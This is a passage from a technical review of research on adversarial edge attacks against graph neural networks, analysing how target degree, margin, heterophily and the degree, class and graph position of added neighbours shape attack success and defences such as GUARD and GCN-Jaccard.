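A fixed budget lets an attacker change a larger share of a low-degree target's edges, and that alone would make these targets easier to misclassify. This probably explains part of the gap in the 2026 benchmark. The 2018 results also suggest this, since 95% of the targets with more than 100 edges were still misclassified when Nettack's budget grew with degree.

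However, comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the budget. The 2018 breakdown is for poisoning, while the 2026 rates for individual degrees are for evasion, and the models and targets also differ. Budgets that grow with degree also still favor attacks on low-degree nodes, because the extra two or three changes matter most there. Nettack's budget allows three changes per edge at degree 1 and about one at degree 100, which could explain some of the small gap that remained in 2018.

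A better test would run the same attack with both kinds of budget, or compare targets at the same ratio of changes to edges, such as degree-1 targets with a budget of one and degree-5 targets with a budget of five. The 2026 experiments might already contain the data for the second comparison. If the gap disappeared at equal ratios, the share of changed edges would explain it. Recording the smallest number of changes needed to misclassify each target would avoid having to choose a budget.

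The more realistic budget depends on what limits the attacker. A fraudster who pays for each fake connection has a fixed budget, so a popular account is much harder to attack. An attacker who mainly wants to avoid notice might be able to change more edges at a popular account, because ten new links stand out less among 500 than among three. Bojchevski and Günnemann justify their budget this way, writing that it keeps degrees from changing noticeably. But if the attacker used the whole budget to add edges, a target of degree 100 would end up with degree 203, which would be easy to notice.

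### Degree and margin

A target with a small margin is close to being misclassified before the attack starts. If low-degree nodes also tend to have small margins, an experiment that sorts targets only by degree will partly measure the effect of margin. The seven-paper graph from earlier can separate the two. The table uses the one-layer GCN, where a paper's margin is twice its score, and shows what happens when the attacker links each of three neural network papers to the theory paper G:

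| Target | Degree | Score before | Score after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 0.167 | −0.125 | 0.292 |
| A | 2 | 0.955 | 0.539 | 0.416 |
| C | 3 | 0.972 | 0.622 | 0.350 |

D and A have the same degree, and the new edge lowers A's score by more than D's, but only D changes label because its score started close to zero. A and C start with almost the same score but have different degrees, and the edge lowers C's score by less than A's. In this example, the margin determines how far a target's score can fall before its label changes, and degree affects how much one edge lowers the score.

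The published experiments do not separate the effects of degree and margin. In the 2018 breakdown, the model correctly classified every target with more than ten edges before the attack, which suggests but does not prove that these nodes also had larger margins. Ngo and colleagues include both degree and margin among their criteria, but they choose each group by only one property, so their highest-degree targets may also have larger margins than their lowest-degree targets.

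A target's degree is a good predictor of whether an attack will succeed, but these results don't show how much of the difference in success is due to degree. Comparing high- and low-degree targets with similar margins, or fitting a regression that includes both degree and margin, would show how much degree matters by itself.

### Failed attacks and robustness certificates

The tested attacks usually failed against high-degree targets, but other attacks might succeed. A greedy attack can miss a combination of edges that works, and the best edge against a surrogate model may not be the best against the real one.

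Ngo and colleagues describe high-degree nodes as having stronger inherent robustness, but success rates alone support only the weaker claim that current attacks seldom cause these nodes to be misclassified with a few changes. A robustness certificate could settle the question for a particular node by proving that no change within a given budget can alter the model's prediction. They left certificates out because most of the defences they tested have no compatible implementation.

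Ngo and colleagues describe an earlier comparison, the Graph Robustness Benchmark, as mainly covering global evasion attacks and including no targeted or poisoning attacks. They also criticise earlier work on degree and margin for relying on one-off case studies or on grouping nodes into bins, often on small datasets such as Cora. Their own test covers more attacks and models, but its rates for individual degrees also come only from Cora and Citeseer.

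### Heterophilic graphs

Two of the six datasets, Chameleon and Squirrel, are heterophilic graphs of Wikipedia pages connected by links. Attacks with a budget of one edge caused undefended models to misclassify an average of 34.0% of the targets in these graphs and 27.8% in the three homophilic ones. Raising the budget to five edges increased the average less in the heterophilic graphs, to 46.9%, than in the homophilic ones, where it reached 52.2%.

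The ranking of the attacks also changed. The table shows the share of targets that a GCN misclassified after an evasion attack with one edge:

| Attack | Cora (homophilic) | Chameleon (heterophilic) | Squirrel (heterophilic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 58.0% | 69.9% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 44.0% | 47.7% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 23.5% | 13.3% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
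| SGA | 26.3% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| L1D-RND | 13.2% | 21.9% | 24.9% |

Across all undefended models and budgets, Nettack had the best average rank on the homophilic graphs, 1.64 out of seven, but fell to 5.48 on the heterophilic ones. FGA improved from 3.10 to 1.92, making it the strongest attack on the heterophilic graphs. L1D-RND moved from last place, at 6.27, to 2.33, although its results varied greatly between runs.

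Ngo and colleagues do not isolate the reason for Nettack's drop. Its linear surrogate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because SGA also uses one and still caused about half of the targets to be misclassified. Researchers who used only Nettack would conclude that a GCN on Squirrel is almost immune to a single changed edge, even though PR-BCD can cause 70% of the targets to be misclassified with one.

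Some defences also look better on these graphs than they are. GNNGuard, which gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, removed every edge in Chameleon. Attacks on the edges could then change no predictions, but only because the model no longer used the graph. RUNG, which reduces the influence of neighbours with very different features, kept misclassification on Squirrel below 3% when the attacker changed one edge after training, but the rate reached 20.5% under FGA when the attacker made the change before training.

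A high average degree is not enough to protect a graph. A single edge did far more damage on Squirrel, a heterophilic graph with about 42 edges for every node, than on Cora, which has fewer than two. Ngo and colleagues had doubted that attacks developed on sparse graphs such as Cora would work as well on real networks, where the average degree is much higher. Because Squirrel and Cora also differ in homophily, the comparison does not show that high degree makes nodes vulnerable. Low-degree targets may still be the easiest to misclassify within Squirrel, but the benchmark reports rates by degree only for the homophilic graphs.

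## Which nodes and edges are used against a target

Targeted attacks mostly add edges, and nearly all the new edges connect the target to nodes of a different class. In citation networks, these added neighbours tend to have low degree. But the attacks use only a small fraction of the low-degree nodes, so low degree alone doesn't explain which nodes they choose.

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the extended journal version of the Nettack paper *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, claims to be the first to identify important patterns in attacks on graph neural networks, and calls this a first step towards detecting such attacks. Other researchers have since measured how often attacks select each node, and the degrees, classes and positions of the selected nodes.

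### The same neighbours for many targets

*GUARD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) counted which nodes three attacks linked to their targets on Cora and Pubmed. The attacks were FGA, SGA and IG-FGSM, which averages gradients between the absence and presence of an edge. The budget for each target was its degree.

The attacks repeatedly chose the same few nodes. The 50 most selected nodes accounted for nearly 90% of selections on Cora and 80% on Pubmed, although they make up only 2% of Cora's nodes and 0.3% of Pubmed's.

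The way gradient attacks rank candidates can explain this. For a one-layer GCN, Li and colleagues show that the best new neighbour *v* for a target *u* of class *y* is the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{\sum_{c} Z_{u,c}\,M_{v,c} - M_{v,y}}{\sqrt{d_v}}$$

Here *M* holds the class scores that the model computes from each node's own features, *Z* holds the predicted class probabilities, and *d* is the degree. The numerator is large when *v*'s features favour other classes over *y*. The ranking depends on the target only through its class and predicted probabilities, so two targets of the same class with similar predictions get nearly the same list of best neighbours. Targets of different classes can share neighbours too, because a node with a high score for one class and equally low scores for all the others is a good choice against any target outside that class.

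*Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* reports a related weakness, that a few "bad-actor" nodes can be enough to compromise a trained graph neural network.

Li and colleagues also report that most of the 500 most selected nodes have a degree of at most 2, and that the pattern is clearer on Pubmed. But 36% of all nodes in Cora and 63% of those in Pubmed have such a low degree. A majority is therefore evidence of a preference for low-degree nodes on Cora but not on Pubmed, where a random sample would also consist mostly of these nodes. The sample of 500 is also much larger than the group of nodes that the attacks mainly select. If each node counts once, the 450 nodes outside the top 50 make up 90% of the sample but at most about a fifth of the selections.

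### Blocking the suspected neighbours

GUARD, the defence that Li and colleagues built on these observations, provides a better test of whether low degree identifies the added neighbours. It makes one list of suspicious nodes for the whole graph and deletes any edge between a protected node and a listed node. It ranks nodes by how strongly their features favour a single class, divided by the square of their degree. For comparison, Li and colleagues also tried a list of random nodes and a list of the lowest-degree nodes.

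The table shows the share of 1,000 targets that a GCN classified correctly after an attack with SGA. Reddit is a social network, and the last three columns differ only in how the list was made:

| Graph | Nodes with degree of at most 2 | Nodes on the list | No defence | Random list | Lowest-degree list | GUARD's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 36% | 200 | 13.8% | 15.3% | 38.7% | 81.7% |
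| Pubmed | 63% | 500 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| OGB-arXiv | 65% | 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 10.1% | 62.3% |
| Reddit | 3% | 20,000 | 3.1% | 4.2% | 86.5% | 89.8% |

On Pubmed, blocking the 500 lowest-degree nodes did not improve accuracy under attack, while blocking GUARD's 500 nodes brought it close to the 84.2% that the GCN reached without an attack. About 12,400 Pubmed nodes have a degree of at most 2, so the lowest-degree list covers only 4% of them and apparently missed the ones that SGA used. On Reddit, only about 7,000 nodes have such a low degree. The lowest-degree list includes all of them and worked almost as well as GUARD's.

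These results suggest that SGA chooses low-degree nodes, but only those whose features strongly indicate one class. Degree alone is a useful guide only where low-degree nodes are scarce.

GUARD works less well against Nettack. On Cora, it raised accuracy from 7.9% to 56.4%, while the lowest-degree list raised it to 22.6%. Nettack therefore seems to use more neighbours that are not on GUARD's list. Its exact scores and its test on the degree distribution could both contribute to this.

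### Degree, class and confidence of the added neighbours

Fang and colleagues measured the added neighbours more directly. They developed three attacks and ran each against 1,000 random test nodes per graph, again with the target's degree as the budget. They then examined the neighbours chosen by the two stronger attacks, NMA and NMAB, which change the graph after training and can only add edges. The table shows the average degree of the neighbours they added:

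| Graph | All nodes | Neighbours added by NMA | Neighbours added by NMAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4.08 | 1.66 | 1.94 |
| Citeseer | 3.48 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Pubmed | 4.50 | 1.15 | 1.22 |

The difference is large, but part of it comes from the design of the attacks. Before estimating damage, each attack ranks every possible neighbour by its dissimilarity to the target divided by the square root of its degree, and keeps only the highest-ranked nodes. For a target with four edges, NMA keeps 20 candidates and NMAB keeps 40, out of almost 2,500 nodes in Cora. High-degree nodes rarely get through this filter, whether or not they would do more damage.

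NMAB keeps twice as many candidates as NMA, and it selected neighbours of slightly higher degree on all three graphs. It also succeeded more often, causing 96.8% of the Cora targets to be misclassified, compared with 93.6% for NMA. Keeping more candidates might therefore raise both the average degree of the selected neighbours and the success rate, but NMAB also searches for good combinations of edges, which alone could explain its higher success rate.

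The selected node can be only slightly more damaging than the alternatives. In the same experiments, Fang and colleagues listed the ten best choices under NMA's filter for one target in Cora. The best single neighbour lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.325, and the tenth best lowered it by 0.253. For pairs of neighbours, the best lowered it by 0.446 and the tenth best by 0.438. Because an attack always picks the top candidate, even a slight advantage for low-degree nodes could produce a strong pattern in the selections, though other nodes would have done nearly as much damage.

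The model was also confident in its predictions for the selected nodes, with an average confidence above 99% on Cora and Pubmed and about 75% on Citeseer. Without the average for all nodes, it is hard to tell whether this confidence is unusual. Still, it is notable because the selected nodes have low degree, and models tend to classify such nodes less accurately. This is consistent with GUARD, whose list also favours low-degree nodes with features typical of one class.

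### Changes around the target

Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *DeepInsight*, compared 17 properties of targets and their surroundings before and after an attack. Six properties, such as degree and closeness centrality, describe the target itself, and 11 describe the subgraph of all nodes within two steps of it. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to tell attacked nodes from clean ones, and then ranked the properties by how much each helped the random forest.

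After Nettack, the target's degree and betweenness centrality (how many shortest paths run through it) rose. The average degree of its neighbours and the average closeness of the nodes in its subgraph fell. Zhu and colleagues infer that Nettack links targets to nodes with low degree and closeness.

A new edge can't make any shortest path longer, so an attack that only adds edges can't lower any node's closeness. Under such an attack, the fall in average closeness must come from less central nodes joining the subgraph. Most of the evidence on added neighbours concerns their degree, but this result is also evidence on whether they are peripheral.

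However, linking the target to random nodes would probably also lower the average degree and centrality of its neighbours. A node with many edges is a neighbour of many nodes, so the neighbours of a typical node have a higher average degree than the graph as a whole, and they also tend to be more central. The fall after Nettack would show a preference only if it were larger than the fall after the same number of random additions.

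Zhu and colleagues also analysed only successful attacks, saying that these show the patterns more clearly. If links to low-degree nodes succeed more often, they will be more common in this sample than among all the edges Nettack selected.

#### The exception of Polblogs

The target's betweenness was the best indicator of a Nettack attack on three citation networks. On Polblogs, the best indicator was the clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of neighbours that link to each other), which rose after the attack. Polblogs is much denser than the citation networks. Its average node has about 26 edges in this version of the dataset, compared with four in Cora.

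Zhu and colleagues attribute the exception to a shortage of low-degree nodes. They argue that when Nettack cannot find enough of them, it instead increases the number of neighbours that the target shares with other nodes. This can work because a two-layer GCN carries information along two-step paths. A node that shares several neighbours with the target is connected to it by several such paths, so its features have more influence on the prediction.

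The explanation is plausible, but Nettack may not have run short of suitable nodes. The average degree of the target's neighbours was also among the four most revealing properties on Polblogs, so degree still mattered there. The results for peripheral nodes make a shortage even less likely.

### Peripheral position and graph orbits

*GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) describes a node's position by the small patterns it belongs to. A graphlet is a connected pattern of a few nodes with all the edges between them. An orbit is a position in a graphlet, and two nodes occupy the same orbit if swapping them can leave the pattern unchanged. The 30 graphlets with two to five nodes have 73 orbits in total.

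Orbit 15 is the end of a path of five nodes. Orbit 18 is the tip of the long arm of a fork, a pattern in which a central node has three neighbours and one of them has a further neighbour. Both are end positions, four steps from the other end of the path and three steps from the other ends of the fork.

In the seven-paper graph, papers A, C, D, E and F form a path of five nodes. A and F are at the ends, which puts them in orbit 15, and D is in the middle. A and D both have degree 2, so orbits can distinguish the positions of nodes that have the same degree.

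A node usually belongs to many graphlets and occupies different orbits in them. Alom and colleagues count how often it occupies each orbit and group nodes by their two most frequent orbits, so a 1518 node is one that most often occupies orbits 15 and 18. Its degree can be higher than 1, because a graphlet includes only some of its neighbours. But a node with many neighbours is often in the middle of a graphlet, so 1518 nodes probably tend to have low degree.

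Alom and colleagues then counted how often Nettack's first and second changes involved a 1518 node:

| Graph | 1518 nodes among all nodes | Among nodes in the first change | Among nodes in the second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24.0% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Citeseer | 22.0% | 51.6% | 61.3% |
| Polblogs | 9.4% | 97.5% | 60.0% |
| Pubmed | 20.1% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| BlogCatalog | 3.3% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

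On Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs, Nettack selected low-degree nodes far more often than a random choice would. This is stronger evidence than a low average degree alone, because it accounts for how common low-degree nodes are in each graph.

The other two graphs don't show a consistent preference. On Pubmed, the share was slightly above the baseline for the first change and half the baseline for the second. On BlogCatalog, a heterophilic network of bloggers, it was below the baseline for the first change and well above it for the second. Alom and colleagues see a similar trend on BlogCatalog, but the first change does not support that reading. The percentages for these two graphs are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 targets each. If so, a single target accounts for 2.5%, and another sample could easily give different results.

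On Pubmed, Nettack may still favor peripheral nodes if "peripheral" is defined more broadly. Its second change involved a 1519 node in 52.5% of cases, although only 23.1% of all nodes are in this group. Orbit 19 is the end of one of the two short arms of the forked pattern, so these nodes too are mostly at the edges of their patterns.

The pattern depends on both the attack and the graph. FGA's first change involved a 1518 node in 60% of cases on Cora but only 20% on Citeseer, slightly less than the share of 1518 nodes in the Citeseer graph. Alom and colleagues conclude that gradient-based attacks predominantly choose 1518 nodes, which is too general.

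The Polblogs result differs from the exception that Zhu and colleagues found. Nettack's first change almost always involved a 1518 node, so it could find peripheral nodes even in this dense graph. The budgets may explain part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues followed the original Nettack settings, in which the budget grows with degree, so the budget for an average target in Polblogs would be more than 20 changes. Alom and colleagues report only the first two changes, and the share of 1518 nodes had already fallen from 97.5% to 60% by the second. Nettack may use the best peripheral nodes first and then use others.

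#### An attack restricted to these nodes

The attack GOttack scores edges much as Nettack does, but considers only 1518 nodes as the other end of each change, which excludes about three quarters of the candidates. With a budget of one edge, its average misclassification rate across five graphs and three models was 45.9%, compared with 44.8% for Nettack. This suggests that the excluded nodes matter little to the attack at that budget.

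An attacker can therefore ignore most of the graph and still be almost as effective. But this doesn't show that 1518 nodes are better than the rest, because the excluded nodes may include many that are nearly as good. Alom and colleagues also tried other groups, which were weaker on average. With one edge, attacks restricted to the 1819, 1519 or 1922 group caused 35% to 37% of the targets to be misclassified, compared with 44% for the 1518 group. Some of these groups are smaller, which gives the attack less choice. On Citeseer, where the 1519 and 1518 groups are almost the same size, the rates against a GCN were 45% and 46%.

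Alom and colleagues argue that peripheral nodes work well because they connect the target to remote parts of the graph. In a homophilic graph, distant nodes are less likely to share a label. As evidence, they report that the attack reduced the target's average distance to nodes with different labels by 0.03 steps and to nodes with the same label by 0.02. This difference is in the predicted direction, but it is very small and can hardly explain misclassification rates of around 40%.

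Low degree is the main alternative explanation. If 1518 nodes usually have few edges, an attack that tends to select low-degree nodes will select many of them even if distance plays no role. Comparing 1518 nodes with other nodes of the same degree and class would distinguish the two explanations. Without this comparison, the evidence shows that attacks often use nodes in peripheral positions, but it doesn't establish that position is the reason.

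### Additions and deletions

Nettack can both add and delete edges, and it mostly adds them, as the rise in its targets' degree in the *DeepInsight* experiments shows. This is partly because there are many more edges to add than to delete, but additions also seem to be more powerful. Li and colleagues cite an experiment from the work on MedianGCN, a defended version of the GCN, in which every possible single addition and deletion was tried and additions were much more successful.

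The seven-paper graph shows why. Paper A and both of its neighbours have the feature +1. In the one-layer model, A's score is a weighted sum of these features with positive weights, so it stays positive whichever edges the attacker deletes. To make it negative, the attacker has to add a link to a theory paper. In the earlier example, deleting C–D flipped D's label only because D already had a neighbour from the other class.

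In a homophilic graph, most nodes have neighbors mainly of their own class. Deleting edges can weaken the support for the correct class, but usually leaves little support for a wrong one. Even if the attacker removes all of a node's edges, the model can use the node's own features. Li and colleagues point out that a GCN then does no worse than an ordinary neural network without a graph, which still classifies many nodes correctly.

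Deletions can succeed against nodes whose own features are misleading. Zhu and colleagues tested GradArgmax, the gradient method of Dai and colleagues, allowing it to delete up to two edges but add none. On the three citation networks, most of the successful attacks left the target with no edges, so these targets had at most two edges to begin with. On Polblogs, where few nodes have so few edges, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. An attack that can only delete edges therefore depends even more on the target's degree.

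Additions are also easier than deletions in many real systems. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop, where users can buy new items but can't delete their purchase history. A study of such a system could reasonably allow only additions. But its results, like those of Fang and colleagues, could not show whether an attacker free to choose either would prefer additions.

### Different labels and dissimilar features

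The clearest pattern is that attacks prefer neighbours from other classes. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, none of the neighbours that NMA and NMAB added on Cora and Pubmed belonged to the target's class, and at most 1% did on Citeseer. With random selection and classes of equal size, the share would have been about 14% on Cora, 17% on Citeseer and 33% on Pubmed. Their filter strengthens the pattern by favouring dissimilar nodes, but any attacker targeting a GCN has a reason to avoid neighbours that support the correct class.

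Which wrong class an attack should use is less obvious. SGA always adds neighbours from the second most likely class, on the assumption that this is the easiest mistake to cause. NMA and NMAB can use any class:

| Graph | Second most likely class (NMA) | Other wrong classes (NMA) | Share of second class if all wrong classes were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 30.5% | 69.5% | 17% |
| Citeseer | 33.7% | 66.2% | 20% |
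| Pubmed | 89.4% | 10.6% | 50% |

NMA chose the second most likely class more often than it would under an even split, but on Cora and Citeseer it used other classes in two thirds of cases. Fang and colleagues conclude that SGA's rule doesn't always give the best attack. A low-degree node classified with high confidence in a less likely class can evidently be a better choice than a weaker candidate from the second most likely class.

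Nodes of different classes usually have different features too. According to Zhu and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples for Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that many attacks connect targets to nodes with different features and labels. Wu and colleagues built a defence on this finding, GCN-Jaccard, which removes edges between nodes with a low Jaccard similarity. For two papers with word sets *P* and *Q*, this is

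$$J(P,Q) = \frac{|P \cap Q|}{|P \cup Q|}$$

the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in either. Two papers with 20 words each, two of them in common, have a similarity of 2/38, or 0.05.

Many adversarial edges appear to join papers with some words in common, because removing edges between papers with none leaves accuracy low. Li and colleagues removed edges between papers whose common words made up less than 1% of all the different words in the pair. Unless a pair contains more than 100 different words, this removes the edge only if the papers have no words in common. On Cora, the defence raised a GCN's accuracy from 7.9% to 35.4% after Nettack and from 13.8% to 30.1% after SGA. On Pubmed, it raised accuracy after SGA only from 4.0% to 8.6%.

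The improvement on Cora shows that some of the damaging edges join papers with no words in common. But the attacks still caused most targets to be misclassified, so many other damaging edges must join papers that share at least one word. A higher threshold would remove more of these edges but might also remove genuine citations. Even at a threshold of 0.01, the defence lowered accuracy on the unattacked graph from 82.7% to 81.6%.

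The feature similarity of adversarial edges should also be compared with that of all the pairs the attack could have linked. Two random papers are less likely to share words than two papers linked by a citation, so even randomly added edges would lower the average similarity across the target's edges. Comparing adversarial edges only with genuine ones therefore overstates how strongly the attack prefers dissimilar nodes.

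### Degree when class and features are the same

Attacks tend to choose nodes that belong to a different class from the target, have features typical of their own class, and have few edges (low degree). To find out whether low degree itself matters, we need to compare nodes that differ only in degree.

The seven-paper graph allows one such comparison. E and G are both theory papers with the feature −1, but E has three edges and G has two. The table shows what happens in the one-layer model when the attacker links A to either paper:

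| Added neighbour | Its degree before the attack | A's score before | A's score after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2 | 0.955 | 0.539 | 0.416 |
| E | 3 | 0.955 | 0.565 | 0.390 |

The link to G does more damage, so degree matters here even though the class and features are the same. More generally, when two candidates have the same positive numerator in the formula from Li and colleagues, the one with the lower degree ranks higher. Fang and colleagues prove that, among candidates of equal degree, those less similar to the target influence it more.

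Degree has a modest effect compared with class. In a one-layer GCN, an added neighbour with four edges must have features about 1.4 times as harmful to match the influence of one with a single edge, and a neighbour with ten edges must have features twice as harmful. A neighbour whose features support the correct class is a poor choice at any degree. This would explain why blocking the lowest-degree nodes on Pubmed failed. Thousands of nodes there have few edges, and their features determine which of them are useful to the attacker.

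None of these experiments compares the damage done by real nodes that match in class and features but differ in degree. Nettack already computes most of the data for this comparison, because it scores every permitted edge before choosing one. Researchers could group those scores by the candidate neighbour's class and predicted class probabilities, then check how much the score falls within each group as degree rises. Repeating this for closeness centrality or orbits, with degree held fixed, would also show whether a peripheral position gives an added neighbour any influence beyond that of its low degree.

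## Why degree matters in neighbourhood averaging

A GCN weights each edge by the degrees of the two nodes it joins. When an attacker links a target *u* to a new neighbour *v*, the features of *v* enter the target's sum with the weight

$$w_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}}$$

Here *d* is a node's number of edges after the attack, and the extra 1 is there because a GCN treats each node as one of its own neighbours. A target that had two neighbours now has three. A leaf, meaning a node that had a single neighbour, now has two. The weight is therefore 1/√(4 × 3), or 0.289. The table compares this with a hub that had 99 neighbours before the attack:

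| Target's neighbours before the attack | Weight of a new leaf | Weight of a new hub |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.289 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 0.080 | 0.014 |

The leaf's features count 5.8 times as much as the hub's at either target. Fang and colleagues also use post-attack degrees when they rank candidate neighbours.

### Outvoting the target's neighbours

Fang and colleagues explain the resilience of high-degree targets by the small weight of each of their neighbours. That is incomplete, because a high degree shrinks the weights of the original neighbours as well as the new one. The target's score in a one-layer model without *W* and σ shows this:

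$$s_u = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u+1}}\left[\frac{x_u}{\sqrt{d_u+1}} + \sum_{v} \frac{x_v}{\sqrt{d_v+1}}\right]$$

The sum runs over the target's neighbours, and *x* is a node's single feature, as in the seven-paper graph. The factor in front is always positive, so it cannot change the label. Inside the brackets, the target's degree affects only the weight of its own feature. A high-degree target is harder to attack mainly because the attacker has more neighbours to outvote.

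Suppose that the target and all its original neighbours have the feature +1, and that each of these neighbours has three edges. Each one adds 1/√4 = 0.5 to the brackets. A new leaf with the feature −1 subtracts 0.577, and a new hub with the same feature subtracts 0.100. The attacker then needs this many new edges to change the label:

| Target's original neighbours | Leaves needed | Hubs needed |
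|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 50 | 44 | 252 |

The number of new edges needed to change a target's label rises roughly in line with its degree. Nettack's budget of the degree plus two would allow four changes at the first target (degree 2) and 52 at the second (degree 50), which is enough to change both labels. A fixed budget of five would be enough only for the first. Real targets often have some neighbours from other classes, so they would need fewer new edges.

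Outvoting doesn't depend on a GCN's particular weights, so it could also help explain why low-degree nodes were easier to misclassify in the DeepWalk experiments.

### What the second layer adds

In a two-layer GCN, the features of *v* reach the target along every two-step route between them, and a route may stay at the same node for one of its steps. Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021), in *Structack*, derive a node's influence in a linear model by adding up all such routes. For two layers and two newly linked nodes with no neighbours in common, their formula becomes

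$$I_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}}\left(\frac{1}{d_u+1} + \frac{1}{d_v+1}\right)$$

For the target with two original neighbours, this gives 0.168 for the leaf and 0.013 for the hub. The leaf's features now count 13 times as much as the hub's, because the first layer has already mixed the hub's features with those of 100 neighbours. Hussain and colleagues conclude that high-degree nodes affect their neighbours' representations less, mainly because of degree normalisation, and base an attack on this.

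But their formula covers only the added neighbour's own features. A hub also passes on the features of its other neighbours, and this can reverse the comparison. In the next table, the target has the feature +1. The leaf, the hub and all their earlier neighbours have the feature −1, and each of those earlier neighbours has three edges. The table shows what the new edge contributes to the target's score:

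| Contribution | Link to the leaf | Link to the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Added neighbour's own feature | −0.168 | −0.013 |
| Features of its earlier neighbours | −0.083 | −0.245 |
| Target's own feature, returning along the new edge | +0.083 | +0.002 |
| Total | −0.168 | −0.256 |

The hub does more damage here, even though its own feature has little weight. A hub surrounded by nodes of the same wrong class can therefore be a good choice for the attacker, which one would not expect from the one-layer formula.

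Attacks may still favour leaves because nodes differ in how strongly their features indicate a class. If the leaf's feature were −2, its total would be −0.337, while the same change to the hub's feature would bring its total only to −0.268. Citation networks have many leaves, so an attacker can look for one with extreme features. A hub mostly passes on an average over its neighbours, which is rarely extreme. This would fit the success of GUARD's list, which favours such leaves. Hubs with neighbours from several classes would also be weaker, because their neighbours' contributions would partly cancel.

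### A hub's influence on the whole graph

A node's total influence is the sum of the weights with which its features enter every node's representation, including its own. If all its neighbours have three edges, one layer gives a node with *d* edges a total of

$$\frac{1}{d+1} + \frac{d}{2\sqrt{d+1}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{d+1}}{2}$$

A node's total influence is 0.85 if it has one edge, 2.44 if it has 24 and 4.96 if it has 99. Each of a hub's edges carries little weight, but the hub has so many that its total influence still grows roughly as the square root of its degree.

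Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, use an exact version of this result. If every node starts with the value √(*d* + 1), a round of GCN averaging leaves all the values unchanged:

$$\sum_{v} \frac{\sqrt{d_v+1}}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}} = \frac{d_u+1}{\sqrt{d_u+1}} = \sqrt{d_u+1}$$

The sum includes *u* itself, so it has *d* + 1 equal terms. Because the values never change, a node's total influence is exactly √(*d* + 1) after any number of layers, provided that each affected node is weighted in proportion to that node's own √(*d* + 1). Mafi and colleagues derive an attack on node features from this result.

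Because of this edge weighting, the best node to edit depends on the attacker's aim. To change one target's label by editing a neighbour's features, the attacker should choose a neighbour of low degree. Editing a hub is better for shifting the representations of as many nodes as possible, but a large total shift need not cause many errors. If each neighbour has three edges, the features of a hub with 99 neighbours enter each neighbour's sum with a weight of only 0.05, which may not be enough to change any label. A leaf's features enter its single neighbour's sum with a weight of 0.35.

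For an attacker who adds edges to damage the whole graph, two effects of a hub's degree offset each other. A new neighbour's features reach the hub with a weight inversely proportional to the square root of the hub's degree. The second layer then spreads them to the hub's neighbours with a total weight that grows at about the same rate as that square root. The total shift among those neighbours hardly depends on the hub's degree, so the formula gives no clear reason to prefer a hub or a low-degree node at that end of the edge.

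### Mean and sum aggregation

Other graph neural networks combine neighbours with different weights. Mean aggregation divides by the degree of the receiving node alone. Sum aggregation, which GIN (the graph isomorphism network) uses, adds the neighbours' representations without scaling them. The table applies the earlier assumptions to a single linear layer of each kind:

| Quantity | GCN | Mean | Sum |
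|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a new leaf at a target with 2 neighbours | 0.289 | 0.250 | 1 |
| Weight of a new hub at the same target | 0.050 | 0.250 | 1 |
| Weight of a new leaf at a target with 50 neighbours | 0.080 | 0.019 | 1 |
| New leaves needed to change the label, 2 neighbours | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| New leaves needed to change the label, 50 neighbours | 44 | 52 | 52 |
| Total influence of a node with 1 edge | 0.85 | 0.75 | 2 |
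| Total influence of a node with 99 edges | 4.96 | 24.76 | 100 |

Under mean aggregation, an added neighbour's direct weight depends on the target's degree but not on its own, and under sum aggregation it depends on neither. Low-degree targets are still easier to misclassify under GCN, mean and sum aggregation, because the attacker has fewer original neighbours to outweigh. Only a GCN gives the attacker a direct reason to prefer added neighbours of low degree. With two layers, mean aggregation also dilutes a high-degree neighbour's own features, though the features of that node's neighbours can compensate, as in a GCN.

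The weight a model gives to a node's own features also matters. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (Wan, Kenlay and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of mean aggregation that gives equal weight to a node's own features and the average of its neighbours' features. With this rule, no number of new neighbours could change the example target's label in a single round of aggregation.

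The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues supports the prediction that low-degree targets are more vulnerable. On Citeseer, the average misclassification rate across four undefended models was 0.84 for targets of degree 1 and 0.01 for targets of degree 15. If the average weights the models equally, each model, including GIN, must have had a rate of at least about 0.34 at degree 1 and at most about 0.06 at degree 15. The vulnerability of low-degree targets is therefore not limited to models that use GCN weights.

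There is less evidence on whether the preferred neighbours differ between architectures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, attacked three kinds of model on Cora: a GCN, SGC (a GCN without the non-linear function between layers) and a simplified GIN. They trained ten models of each kind and then changed 1,000 edges, almost a fifth of the number in the graph. Their attack, Prob-PGD, maximises the expected change in the nodes' representations without using labels. An older attack, Wst-PGD, instead maximises the largest change possible for any features. The table shows the models' accuracy:

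| Model | No attack | Random changes | Wst-PGD | Prob-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80.1% | 78.3% | 78.5% | 77.9% |
| SGC | 80.3% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| Simplified GIN | 74.9% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 56.7% |

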